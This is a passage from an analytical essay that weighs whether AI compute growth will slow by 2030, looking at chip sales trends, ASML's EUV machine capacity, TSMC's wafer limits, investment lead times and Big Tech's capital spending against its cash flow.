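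OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecast a "low double-digit" number for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, and OpenAI could devote 80% of it to training, as the 2024 study assumed, it would have 9.6 gigawatts for a single run, more than Epoch AI expected any company to be able to gather by 2030. But OpenAI may need much more than 20% of its capacity to serve customers.

The expected change in number format has largely happened too. Epoch AI believes major developers now widely use 8-bit arithmetic for training. Developers got this efficiency gain well before 2030, but they can't get it again.

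It is harder to tell whether the training runs themselves are on schedule. Epoch AI estimates that they have recently grown 4- to 5-fold a year, but it has little data on the leading companies' models since early 2025.

The study's claim that a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run will be possible could also be right even if overall growth slows a lot, because it needs less growth in chip supply than a general extrapolation does. At the cautious end of the study's range, a 10²⁹ FLOP run would need 20 million H100-equivalents, so a run twice as large would need 40 million. If one company could get only 10% of the world's chips, the world would need 400 million. About 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025, so the stock would have to grow 1.8-fold a year to reach 400 million by the end of 2030. With the study's central estimate of what a run needs and a 40% share for one company, growth of about 1.2-fold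 a year would be enough.

### Shortages and investment

The general argument against predictions of a slowdown is that shortages encourage new supply. When one component holds back an industry, buyers will pay more for it and commit to larger orders, so its makers can justify building new factories. A forecaster who assumes supply will stay fixed during a shortage will therefore predict too little growth.

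Advanced packaging is the main example. In 2023, demand for Nvidia's H100 rose faster than TSMC could expand its CoWoS packaging lines. TSMC added capacity, and Nvidia's quarterly AI chip sales rose 2.7-fold in a year, from about 400,000 in the third quarter of 2023 to nearly 1.07 million in the third quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI's sales table. All of these chips needed advanced packaging, so a shortage that looked like a serious limit in 2023 did not prevent rapid growth in 2024.

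Epoch AI still counted packaging as a bottleneck in 2025. TSMC and its suppliers had increased packaging capacity quickly enough for sales to keep growing, but demand had risen too. This is still good evidence for extrapolation, which requires fast supply growth but not an end to shortages.

The easing of the packaging shortage is weaker evidence that the next bottleneck will be as easy to relieve. Packaging was a small part of a much larger industry in 2023. By Dean's estimate, AI chips used very little of the capacity of TSMC's most advanced production lines that year, so once TSMC had more packaging capacity, there were plenty of processor dies to package. As AI takes a larger share of those lines, further growth will require new chip factories and more of ASML's EUV machines, which take longer to build than packaging lines.

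There were signs of another shortage in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year. Higher prices give suppliers a reason to expand, as the argument predicts, but a lasting limit on supply would also raise prices at first, so the increase alone doesn't show whether the shortage is temporary.

### Room for the leading developers to grow

A few AI developers could keep expanding their computing power at the recent pace for some time, even if growth in the world total slowed, by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share rose that year.

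Epoch AI illustrates how long developers' computing power can grow faster than the world total. In its example, two developers together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it each year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If the world total only doubles each year, they would need all of it after 2.3 years.

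Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on computing still seems to be growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that it was growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

This makes it more plausible that the largest training runs will keep growing for the next few years, but less plausible that they will do so indefinitely. Once a few developers use most of the world's chips, their use can't grow faster than the total supply. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining 4-fold annual growth would then require total capital spending to more than double each year. It considers that feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

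### Evidence of a slowdown

The strongest evidence against this view in the sales data is that growth in additions has already slowed, from roughly 6-fold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since. A forecaster who extended the 2023 rate would have greatly overestimated additions within a year.

The size of the slowdown in growth since 2023 depends on which companies the count includes. The table below compares third-quarter figures from Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table, in millions of H100-equivalents.

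| Third quarter | All designers covered | Growth on a year earlier | Nvidia alone | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.07 | | 0.07 | |
| 2023 | 0.39 | 5.3-fold | 0.34 | 4.6-fold |
| 2024 | 1.36 | 3.5-fold | 0.83 | 2.4-fold |
| 2025 | 3.89 | 2.9-fold | 2.37 | 2.9-fold |

For all designers combined, growth appears to slow every year. For Nvidia alone, it falls sharply in 2024 and then picks up in 2025, when buyers switched to Blackwell chips. The two patterns differ mostly because the records for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start only in 2024, which makes total growth that year look higher than it was. Without those three companies, growth in 2024 was 2.6-fold rather than 3.5-fold.

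The same gap makes the fitted line for the 3.3-fold trend somewhat too steep, because the three companies appear suddenly in the data. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because it puts their share of production at less than 10% in early 2024, but in the table they account for about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of that year.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting date. Nvidia's quarterly sales grew 3.2-fold a year between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025, but only 2.6-fold a year if the comparison starts in 2023. An earlier series from Epoch AI starts in 2019, covers only Nvidia and measures the stock, which grew about 2.3-fold a year. Someone who expects the trends to hold can reasonably reply that 2023 was the exception, and that growth returned to about its earlier pace when the surge after ChatGPT ended.

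That reply would be less convincing if growth were still falling, and the data for 2026 are unclear. According to the January table, companies bought about 9 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2025. Epoch AI later estimated that total computing power grew 2.6-fold over the following year, which implies that companies bought about 20 million in that year. Purchases therefore grew about 2.2-fold, slightly below the 2.5-fold trend, but this calculation combines two editions of the data, so the difference could easily come from revisions.

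Epoch AI also sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but says it is not statistically significant, meaning that ordinary variation between quarters could produce a similar pattern even if the underlying growth rate hadn't changed. This doesn't show that growth is steady, because about ten quarters of data are too few to detect a moderate slowdown reliably. Yet a moderate slowdown would matter by 2030, when yearly additions would be 39 times their 2026 level if they grew 2.5-fold a year, but 23 times if they grew 2.2-fold.

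A pause between chip generations could also explain weaker growth in 2026. Some buyers may have waited for Rubin, and sales should recover once Nvidia ships it in large numbers. A switch to more powerful chips can raise growth quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, the total computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled. The number of chips rose only about 65%, and the rest of the gain came from a switch to more powerful ones. The quarter's total was about 2.5 times the January table's figure for Google's TPUs a year earlier.

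## The view that chip manufacturing will slow growth

Chipmakers raised AI chip output quickly up to 2026, partly by giving AI the capacity that used to serve phones and PCs. Once AI uses most of the advanced production lines, AI chip output can grow only as fast as the capacity of those lines. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed this limit in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He expects ASML's output of EUV lithography machines to become the main constraint on AI computing power by 2028 or 2029.

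### Patel's calculation

Patel argues that chip manufacturing will slow growth because chip factories take longer to build than data centres. A data centre takes less than a year, and Amazon has built one in eight months. A chip factory takes two to three years, and the machines inside it also have long lead times. The shortages of recent years were in packaging, power and buildings, which are simpler to expand than chip manufacturing. During those years, chipmakers could also shift capacity from phones and PCs to AI. Patel thinks there is little left to shift, since Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix.

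He then works out how much EUV printing a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires. Filling one gigawatt of data-centre capacity takes about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from its older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the type of memory chip used in HBM.

To print each layer of a chip, TSMC coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines light on it in a pattern set by a mask. A 3 nm wafer goes through this about 70 times, and about 20 of those passes need an EUV machine. One gigawatt of data-centre capacity requires 55,000 of these wafers, which need about 1.1 million EUV passes. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million.

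Patel assumes that an EUV machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it makes

$$75 \times 0.9 \times 8{,}760 \approx 590{,}000 \text{ passes}$$

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines per gigawatt of chips a year, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. He estimates that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines and that ASML would deliver about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 100 a year by 2030. That makes around 700 machines by the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if the machines were used for nothing else.

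The 200 gigawatts are annual additions, so total capacity could be much larger. The figure is also about ten times the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected the US to add in 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would use about a quarter of the 200 gigawatts.

The same calculation works with other assumptions. If *N* is the number of machines, *r* the wafers each exposes per hour, *u* the fraction of time it runs, *s* the share of machine time that goes to AI and *E* the number of EUV passes per gigawatt, the most that chipmakers can supply in a year is

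$$G = \frac{N \times r \times u \times 8{,}760 \times s}{E}$$

With Patel's numbers and *s* = 1, this gives 207 gigawatts. The difference from 200 is only his rounding.

### Machine speed and the number of passes

Patel's 75 wafers an hour is far below what ASML advertises. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C* page, for a model that entered production use in 2019, gives at least 170 wafers an hour at a low dose of light and 135 at a higher dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. The dose is the light energy each square centimetre of wafer receives, and a higher dose slows the machine. The trade journalist Paul van Gerven reports that, at the higher dose, the next model managed 160 wafers an hour and its successor, the NXE:3800E, over 220. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) puts the NXE:3800E at 230 now. At that speed, 700 machines could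 supply over 600 gigawatts of chips a year.

On average, factories run well below these speeds. Fred Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE* summarises figures that ASML presented at a conference. In the second quarter of 2021, between 92 and 102 machines exposed about 11 million wafers, or roughly 50 per machine per hour, including downtime. Patel assumes 67.5 on the same basis (90% of 75). The best machines in 2021 reached 2,500 wafers a day, or about 104 an hour, which is about twice the average.

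Part of the gap comes from machines that are idle, under repair or busy with research. An analysis on the industry site SemiWiki concluded that either EUV machines ran at 120 wafers an hour or more but were idle over 60% of the time, or their average speed was often below 40 wafers an hour. Difficult layers also need a higher dose than the one ASML uses for its ratings. Breakdowns explain less of the gap. SemiWiki reported in 2022 that EUV machines were available a little under 90% of the time, and the newest model about 93%, so Patel's 90% looks right.

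Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour seems reasonable for the machines that factories already had, but too low for new ones. In 2021 the fleet averaged about 38% of the NXE:3400C's rated 135 wafers an hour. If new machines also average 38% of their rating, an NXE:3800E exposes about 88 wafers an hour, including downtime, which is 30% more than Patel assumes. He acknowledged leaving out speed improvements to keep the calculation simple.

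The number of passes may also be too low, in which case the ceiling would fall again. Once the passes for the 3 nm and 5 nm wafers are subtracted, Patel's total leaves about 800,000 for 170,000 memory wafers, or just under five each. The 2022 SemiWiki article gave a figure of around eight critical layers on a DRAM wafer and suggested that EUV exposures could eventually reach ten. With eight passes per memory wafer, a gigawatt would need about 2.6 million in total, and with ten about 2.9 million, which would lower the ceiling by a fifth to a third. Memory makers do seem to be moving towards more EUV passes. In a July interview, ASML (2026) executives said that the latest memory processes require more lithography, including more EUV.

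### The share that AI can take

Patel's 200 gigawatts would leave no EUV machines for phones, PCs or ordinary servers, and he doesn't expect AI to take them all. His figures allow a rough estimate of the share AI already uses. He expected the US to add 20 gigawatts in 2026. If the US gets about 72% of the world's AI chips, as Epoch AI's sales data suggest, the world total is around 28 gigawatts. At 2 million passes per gigawatt, that would use about a third of the yearly capacity of 275 machines. The true share is probably lower, because Rubin was only starting to ship and most of the chips installed in 2026 were made with TSMC's older process.

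AI could therefore at most triple, or perhaps quadruple, its use of EUV machines by displacing other products. How much it displaces them depends on more than price. Patel says TSMC prefers to give capacity to steadier businesses. For example, Amazon's general-purpose processor, Graviton, and its AI chip, Trainium, are both made on the 3 nm process, but TSMC is keener to supply Graviton because it expects demand for it to last. Nvidia got most of the 3 nm supply by ordering earlier than Google and Amazon. Patel says customers secure capacity early by signing orders they can't cancel and sometimes paying deposits.

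Patel's interviewer suggested that chipmakers could also get around the limit by using older factories to make 7 nm chips, a process that can run on the older and more plentiful deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform a little over 1,000 trillion. This is only a threefold gain, and some of it came from better design. The interviewer reasoned that if there are as many 7 nm wafers as 3 nm ones and each does half as much, the older factories might add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

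Patel replied that peak speed understates the difference. Large models run on many chips at once. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for instance, split its model across 160 GPUs. Data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second, between chips in a rack at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. When each chip does less of the work, more data has to move over the slower connections between chips and racks. Patel says that Blackwell outperforms the H100's generation about twentyfold when both run certain models at 100 tokens a second.

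But that example also partly supports the opposing view. Patel notes that both generations use the same manufacturing process, so the twentyfold gain must have come from design, memory and networking. He accepts that engineers could bring some of those improvements to a new 7 nm chip, and he thinks buyers may turn to old production lines if they become desperate enough. Such chips would use more electricity than newer ones for the same work, so each gigawatt of capacity would provide less computing power.

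China is unlikely to raise the limit on chip production much by 2030. Patel expects Chinese firms to have working EUV machines by then but not to make them in large numbers.

### Wafer capacity in 2026

The EUV ceiling limits the whole industry around 2030. TSMC's advanced manufacturing capacity can run short much sooner, because TSMC decides years ahead how many factories to build and has to divide their output among its customers.

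In April 2025, Dean thought chip manufacturing was very unlikely to slow growth within three years. AI chips had taken up a tiny share of TSMC's combined 5 nm and 3 nm lines in 2023, and those lines were reportedly running at as little as 70% of capacity. He calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need at most about 40% of the lines by 2027, without counting the roughly 15% that TSMC was adding each year.

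A year later, there was far less room for growth than Dean had expected. Apple had taken the vast majority of 3 nm output in 2025, according to Patel, but it was moving to TSMC's newer 2 nm process and AI chips were taking its place. Rubin, Google's newest TPU and Amazon's Trainium 3 all use 3 nm. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia alone to have over 70% of 3 nm capacity by 2027. That figure isn't directly comparable with Dean's 40%, because it includes Nvidia's processors and networking chips and Dean's also covers the 5 nm lines.

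Patel also gives an example of wafers running short. He says that when Google asked TSMC for more capacity towards the end of 2025, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026. He admits he pieced this together from supply-chain data. ASML's executives gave some support for the general point in July, when they said customers were trying to add a lot of capacity at 5, 4 and 3 nm because of demand from AI.

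Dean seems mainly to have underestimated demand. AI computing power has grown faster than he forecast, so it reached the limits of TSMC's production lines sooner. The shortage therefore doesn't show that growth has already slowed to the rate at which TSMC expands.

TSMC's 3 nm capacity may be close to limiting growth. Patel's interviewer guessed that TSMC makes about 150,000 wafers a month on the 3 nm process. At 55,000 wafers a gigawatt, that would support about 33 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year if Apple and every other customer gave up their share. The world was adding perhaps 28 gigawatts in 2026. Using only Rubin chips for those additions would take about 85% of the 3 nm capacity, and doubling the additions would take far more than all of it. The interviewer's guess could easily be wrong by a third, but even 200,000 wafers a month would allow only 44 gigawatts a year. Further growth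 needs new 3 nm lines or a move to 2 nm, which in March 2026 Patel considered suitable only for mobile chips.

### How fast ASML and TSMC are expanding

In March, Patel doubted that ASML could make many more than 100 EUV machines a year by 2030, largely because its suppliers had not prepared for it. Each machine has four main parts. The light source, built in San Diego, hits droplets of molten tin with a laser three times to make them emit EUV light. The stage that holds the mask comes from Connecticut and accelerates at about nine times the force of gravity. The stage that moves the wafer and the mirrors that focus the light come from Europe. Each machine has around 18 mirrors, and a flaw in any of their extremely thin coatings can ruin the result. Patel guessed that Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, has fewer than a thousand people working on them. After assembling a machine in the Netherlands,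 ASML takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there over many months.

He also blamed suppliers' caution. In his account, OpenAI and Anthropic know how much computing power they want, Nvidia plans for a bit less, and each company further down the supply chain plans for less again. Some prepare for only half of what their customers will need. Firms that have survived several booms and busts have good reason to be cautious, since a half-empty factory is very expensive.

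That caution has since eased. ASML (2026) announced in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, planned to add 30% to that capacity for 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. Tom's Hardware puts this at about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, compared with 44 shipped in 2025. If ASML reaches 110, it will pass Patel's figure for 2030 two years early. According to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), ASML's managers expected to add this capacity without new clean rooms, which would remove one source of delay.

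In its third-quarter results in October, ASML (2026) said its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would still not fully meet demand, and that it was looking for ways to increase supply in 2028 by more than the second 30%. Some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. These results support both sides, because EUV machines are becoming scarce earlier than Patel predicted, but ASML is also responding faster than he expected.

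New machines are getting faster too. Tom's Hardware reports that in early 2027 ASML will introduce a model rated at 260 wafers an hour. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in factories. These are mostly software and take little machine time to install. ASML has been developing a much brighter light source that could allow 330 wafers an hour, but 3DTested's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech, plans to increase speed* dates it to 2030 or later.

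The table below recalculates the ceiling with these plans. It starts 2026 with 275 machines, the middle of Patel's range, and keeps his 2 million passes per gigawatt. In the last two rows, machines delivered in 2026 or later average 38% of their rated speed, which is 88 wafers an hour for those delivered in 2026 and 100 for later ones. Older machines stay at Patel's speed.

| Assumptions | Machines at the end of 2030 | Ceiling if AI gets everything (GW a year) | Ceiling if AI gets half (GW a year) |
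|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, March 2026 | 700 | 207 | 103 |
| ASML's plans, then 110 machines a year | 755 | 223 | 112 |
| The same, with faster new machines | 755 | 288 | 144 |
| As above, but output keeps rising 30% a year after 2028 | 864 | 336 | 168 |

ASML's extra machines alone raise the ceiling by only 8%, because most of the 2030 fleet appears in both calculations. The machines' speed matters more, and the two changes together raise the ceiling by about 40%, though most or all of that gain disappears if memory wafers come to need eight or ten EUV passes. The table also leaves out ASML's more advanced High-NA machines, which Intel already uses in production and which TSMC plans to adopt only in 2030 or 2031.

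The ceilings apply to a fleet that is complete at the end of 2030. A machine that arrives late that year takes months to install, and its chips then need packaging and a data centre. Patel's 200 gigawatts a year would therefore come in 2031 rather than 2030.

Chipmaking machines also need factories to house them, and TSMC has been expanding more cautiously than its customers would like. Patel's interviewer, citing a SemiAnalysis article, put TSMC's capital expenditure at about $100 billion over three years, rising from $30 billion a year to $40 billion. Nvidia, which uses only part of TSMC's capacity, was by then taking in about $160 billion a year. ASML expects its sales to advanced logic manufacturers to grow about 25% in 2026, a third of the growth it expects from memory makers. Equipment sales are only a rough guide to future output, but 25% is slow for an industry whose largest customers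 want to double their purchases.

Packaging capacity has grown much faster. Dean cites reports that TSMC's advanced packaging capacity grew 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024. If TSMC then kept to its plan of 1.6-fold growth a year, packaging capacity was growing at a rate that processor die production could not sustain for long. This fits Patel's view that packaging is a temporary problem and makes wafers the more likely limit towards 2030.

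### Forecasts that include a slowdown

In several forecasts, growth in chip production falls to about 1.25-fold a year. That rate seems plausible given ASML's plans. There were 275 EUV machines in use at the start of 2026, and deliveries of 65, 85 and 110 over the next three years would increase that number by 24%, 25% and 26%. The fleet grows more slowly than ASML's output, which rises by about 30% a year, because each year's deliveries are small compared with the number of machines already in use. New machines are also faster, so total EUV capacity grows by 31% to 35% a year through 2028, then by 25% and 20% in the following two years if deliveries level off at 110.

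These rates limit chip area, but computing power can grow faster because performance per unit of area also improves. At Dean's yearly rate of improvement, area growth of 1.25- to 1.33-fold a year would raise computing power 1.7- to 1.8-fold a year, well below the recent 2.5-fold. Even that may be slightly optimistic, since part of the improvement comes from finer processes that need more EUV passes.

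The compute forecast in Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, relies on this argument. It projects that growth in AI computing power will fall from 3.4-fold a year historically to about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of EUV lithography. World capacity would rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031, below the AI Futures Project's 2025 estimate of 435 gigawatts by 2030. Europe 2031 bases the slowdown on newer AI Futures Project work that was still forthcoming when the scenario was written.

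The slowdown in this forecast probably looks steeper than it is because the units change. The historical growth rate of 3.4-fold a year is close to Epoch AI's 3.3-fold for computing power, but the forecast is in gigawatts, which grow more slowly because each generation of chips does more with the same power. In Dean's estimates, the electricity needed for one H100-equivalent falls from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 0.55 in 2027, so a gigawatt supports about 1.24 times as much computing each year. The forecast growth from 30 to 370 gigawatts by the end of 2031 averages 1.5-fold a year. If efficiency keeps improving at Dean's rate, computing power would grow about 1.9-fold a year.

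Europe 2031 checks its forecast against Patel's calculation. It estimates that EUV machines could supply a total of 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 to 2031 if all their capacity went to AI, or 390 to 430 gigawatts if half did. The forecast requires about 340 gigawatts of net additions, which is within even the lower estimate.

The check is less informative about the final years, when the limit is supposed to matter most. Growth of 1.25-fold to 370 gigawatts means adding 74 gigawatts in 2031. Half of Patel's ceiling is about 100 gigawatts, so EUV machines alone would allow faster growth than forecast. Replacing old chips might use up the difference. If chips last four years, replacing those from 2027 could take another 50 gigawatts or so in 2031. If they last six, far fewer need replacing, and the 1.25-fold rate needs some other explanation, such as the limits on memory and packaging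 that the team also mentions. ASML's new plans further weaken the case for a rate as low as 1.25-fold by 2031.

### Whether money would run out first

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion. At that price, 200 gigawatts a year would cost $10 trillion, roughly a third of US annual GDP. The 3.5 EUV machines needed to make the chips for each gigawatt cost only about $1.2 billion. Buyers who can afford the data centre can easily pay more for lithography, so the obstacle to getting more machines is time. But the supply of machines will limit growth only if buyers can pay for the data centres.

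The next table shows how much the world would have to spend each year for AI to use half of all EUV capacity. It is based on ASML's plans with faster new machines and deliveries levelling off at 110 a year, and it includes only machines in place when the year begins.

| Year | EUV capacity (GW of AI chips) | Half of it (GW) | Cost at $50 billion a gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 106 | 53 | $2.7 trillion |
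| 2028 | 144 | 72 | $3.6 trillion |
| 2029 | 192 | 96 | $4.8 trillion |
| 2030 | 240 | 120 | $6.0 trillion |
| 2031 | 288 | 144 | $7.2 trillion |

Patel estimated total spending in 2026 at around $1 trillion, including $600 billion from Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft. Some of it pays for later years, such as Google's deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. If spending doubles every year from there, it reaches $4 trillion in 2028 and EUV machines become the limit that year, close to Patel's prediction. If it grows 50% a year, it doesn't catch up with the EUV limit until 2031. At 30% a year, it stays well below the limit throughout this period, reaching only about half of what is needed by 2031.

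A shortage would probably also raise the price of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, as memory makers' price increases already have, so the same money would buy fewer chips. TSMC could still run short of capacity at much lower spending, because it builds for the demand it expects rather than for the maximum output that ASML's machines would allow. The EUV ceiling matters before 2030 only if investment keeps growing at close to its 2026 pace. Capital expenditure at the five largest buyers more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and one more year of doubling after 2027 would be enough to reach the ceiling.

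## The view that money and lead times will slow growth

Spending on AI computing could slow before the supply of ASML's EUV machines limits growth. Investors may want to see what each expansion earns before they pay for a bigger one, and bigger expansions take longer to build. The largest technology companies now spend more on data centres and equipment than their businesses bring in, so further growth depends on lenders and shareholders.

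### Epoch AI's lead-time argument

Epoch AI set out the argument about lead times in an essay using data from mid-2025. Nobody knows how much a thousandfold increase in computing power would earn, and it would probably cost at least a thousand times as much. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI therefore expects investors to scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, checking the returns from each step before paying for the next.

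They can't see those returns until the new capacity is running and customers are using the product built on it. Epoch AI estimated how this lead time grows with the size of the investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
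| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's rule is that each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to lead times, because going from $30 million to $300 billion, which is four tenfold increases, adds four to five years. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing in mid-2025 and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Applying the rule, Epoch AI found that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

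The forecast covers all of a developer's computing power. Epoch AI thought training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers could move more of their existing capacity to training.

### How the delay reaches five years

Growth from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 67-fold, or 1.8 tenfold increases, so by Epoch AI's rule the lead time grows by only 1.8 years. Epoch AI says that the delays accumulate but doesn't give the formula. The calculation gives five years if the extra lead time lengthens every round of investment.

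Without delays, OpenAI would double its computing and a bit more (2.2-fold) every year, and it would need 5.3 such rounds. Each round is about a third of a tenfold increase, so it makes the next one about four months longer. If OpenAI has already grown by *x* tenfold increases, its next round takes 1 + *x* years. The total time to grow by *X* tenfold increases is then

$$T = \frac{1}{\log_{10} 2.2}\int_0^X (1+x)\,dx = \frac{X + X^2/2}{0.342}$$

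With *X* = 1.82, the first term gives 5.3 years of ordinary growth and the second gives 4.9 years of delay. Adding both to mid-2025 puts OpenAI at a trillion dollars in late 2035. The next table shows the path this formula implies.

| OpenAI's computing | Date at 2.2-fold growth | Date with longer lead times | Growth per year by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | early 2027 | mid-2027 | 1.7-fold |
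| $150 billion | mid-2028 | end of 2029 | 1.5-fold |
| $500 billion | end of 2029 | 2033 | 1.4-fold |
| $1 trillion | late 2030 | late 2035 | 1.3-fold |

At the end of the essay, Epoch AI uses a smaller number, eight months for each tenfold increase, and considers four months plausible. With these figures, the delay shrinks in proportion, to 3.2 or 1.6 years, and the trillion dollars would arrive in 2034 or 2032.

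The result depends most on whether investors really wait. If OpenAI placed its orders further ahead as lead times grew, longer lead times wouldn't slow it down. Epoch AI's own numbers suggest that developers weren't waiting in 2025. Its table shows that an investment of $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years to pay off, yet OpenAI's compute was more than doubling every year, so OpenAI must have started new projects before it knew how the last ones had done. Waiting is also risky. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how AI developers often have to buy capacity before they know the demand for it, and how they lose customers if they buy too little.

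### What has happened since mid-2025

OpenAI's spending has grown faster than either version of the forecast. Epoch AI based its growth rate of 2.2-fold a year on OpenAI's annual spending on computing, which Epoch estimated at about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. The version with longer lead times has spending doubling over the next year, to about $26 billion. OpenAI planned to spend nearly twice that, $50 billion, in 2026.

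The value of OpenAI's computing is harder to compare, because $15 billion is much less than it would cost to build everything the company uses. Epoch AI later converted OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At Patel's price of $50 billion a gigawatt, 1.9 gigawatts would cost about $95 billion to build, and a trillion dollars would buy 20 gigawatts. If OpenAI has about 12 gigawatts in 2027, in line with its own forecast, it will have more than half of that, though other companies will have supplied much of the money.

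Data centres have also been built faster than the essay expected. It expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI has since projected January 2028. The same is not true of chip factories, as TSMC's shortage of 3 nm capacity shows. Late deliveries also still hold back some spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

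This is only an early test, because the model predicts a large slowdown only after a developer has grown about tenfold, and OpenAI hasn't grown that much since mid-2025. But the assumption that investors pause between steps already looks doubtful.

### Capital expenditure and cash flow

Most of the money comes from a few companies, so their accounts are a good guide to how long spending can keep growing. The table below shows capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. The 2024 figure is derived from Fitzgerald's comparison with the latest quarter, and the 2025 growth rate comes from Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026).

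| Year | Capital expenditure | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250bn | |
| 2025 | about $400bn | 60% |
| 2026, company plans in October | $720bn to $740bn | about 80% |
| 2027, Fitzgerald's estimate | about $1,000bn | about 37% |

The companies have not yet given figures for their 2027 spending. Alphabet expects a significant increase and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". The Chinese news report *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) gives an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion. If that covers the same four companies, their spending would grow by 78%, about as fast as in 2026. If they spent $1 trillion instead, the growth rate would halve. Newer buyers could make up some of the difference. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026.

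In June 2026, Epoch AI compared capital expenditure with operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. It fitted exponential trends to the quarterly accounts of the same four companies and Oracle, from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. On those trends, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and free cash flow, the difference between them, would turn negative. The crossing could come between the second quarter and the fourth, depending on where the cash-flow trend started.

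Epoch AI got the overall timing right. The five companies spent $230 billion in the third quarter, more than their operating cash flow of $199 billion, according to CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026), which relays figures from Binance Research. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that spending overtook cash flow in the second quarter. Over the first nine months, Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, counted $556.9 billion of capital expenditure against $542.9 billion of operating cash flow. Spending had never before exceeded cash flow in his data, which go back to 2011.

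Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. The table below combines figures from *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Murugaboopathy, 王 and Ehsan, 2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | When Epoch AI expected a negative figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $42.4bn | $75.9bn | −$33.5bn | mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $42.3bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn | early 2027 |
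| Meta | $32.8bn | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | $58.0bn | $39.4bn | $18.6bn | third quarter of 2028 |

Alphabet's free cash flow had already turned negative in the second quarter, three quarters earlier than expected, and Meta's turned negative a year earlier than expected. Alphabet's third-quarter figure includes a $5.2 billion fine from the European Union but would have been negative without it. All five companies were still profitable when Epoch AI published its analysis. They pay for a data centre upfront but deduct its cost from their profits over many years.

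### Borrowing and share sales

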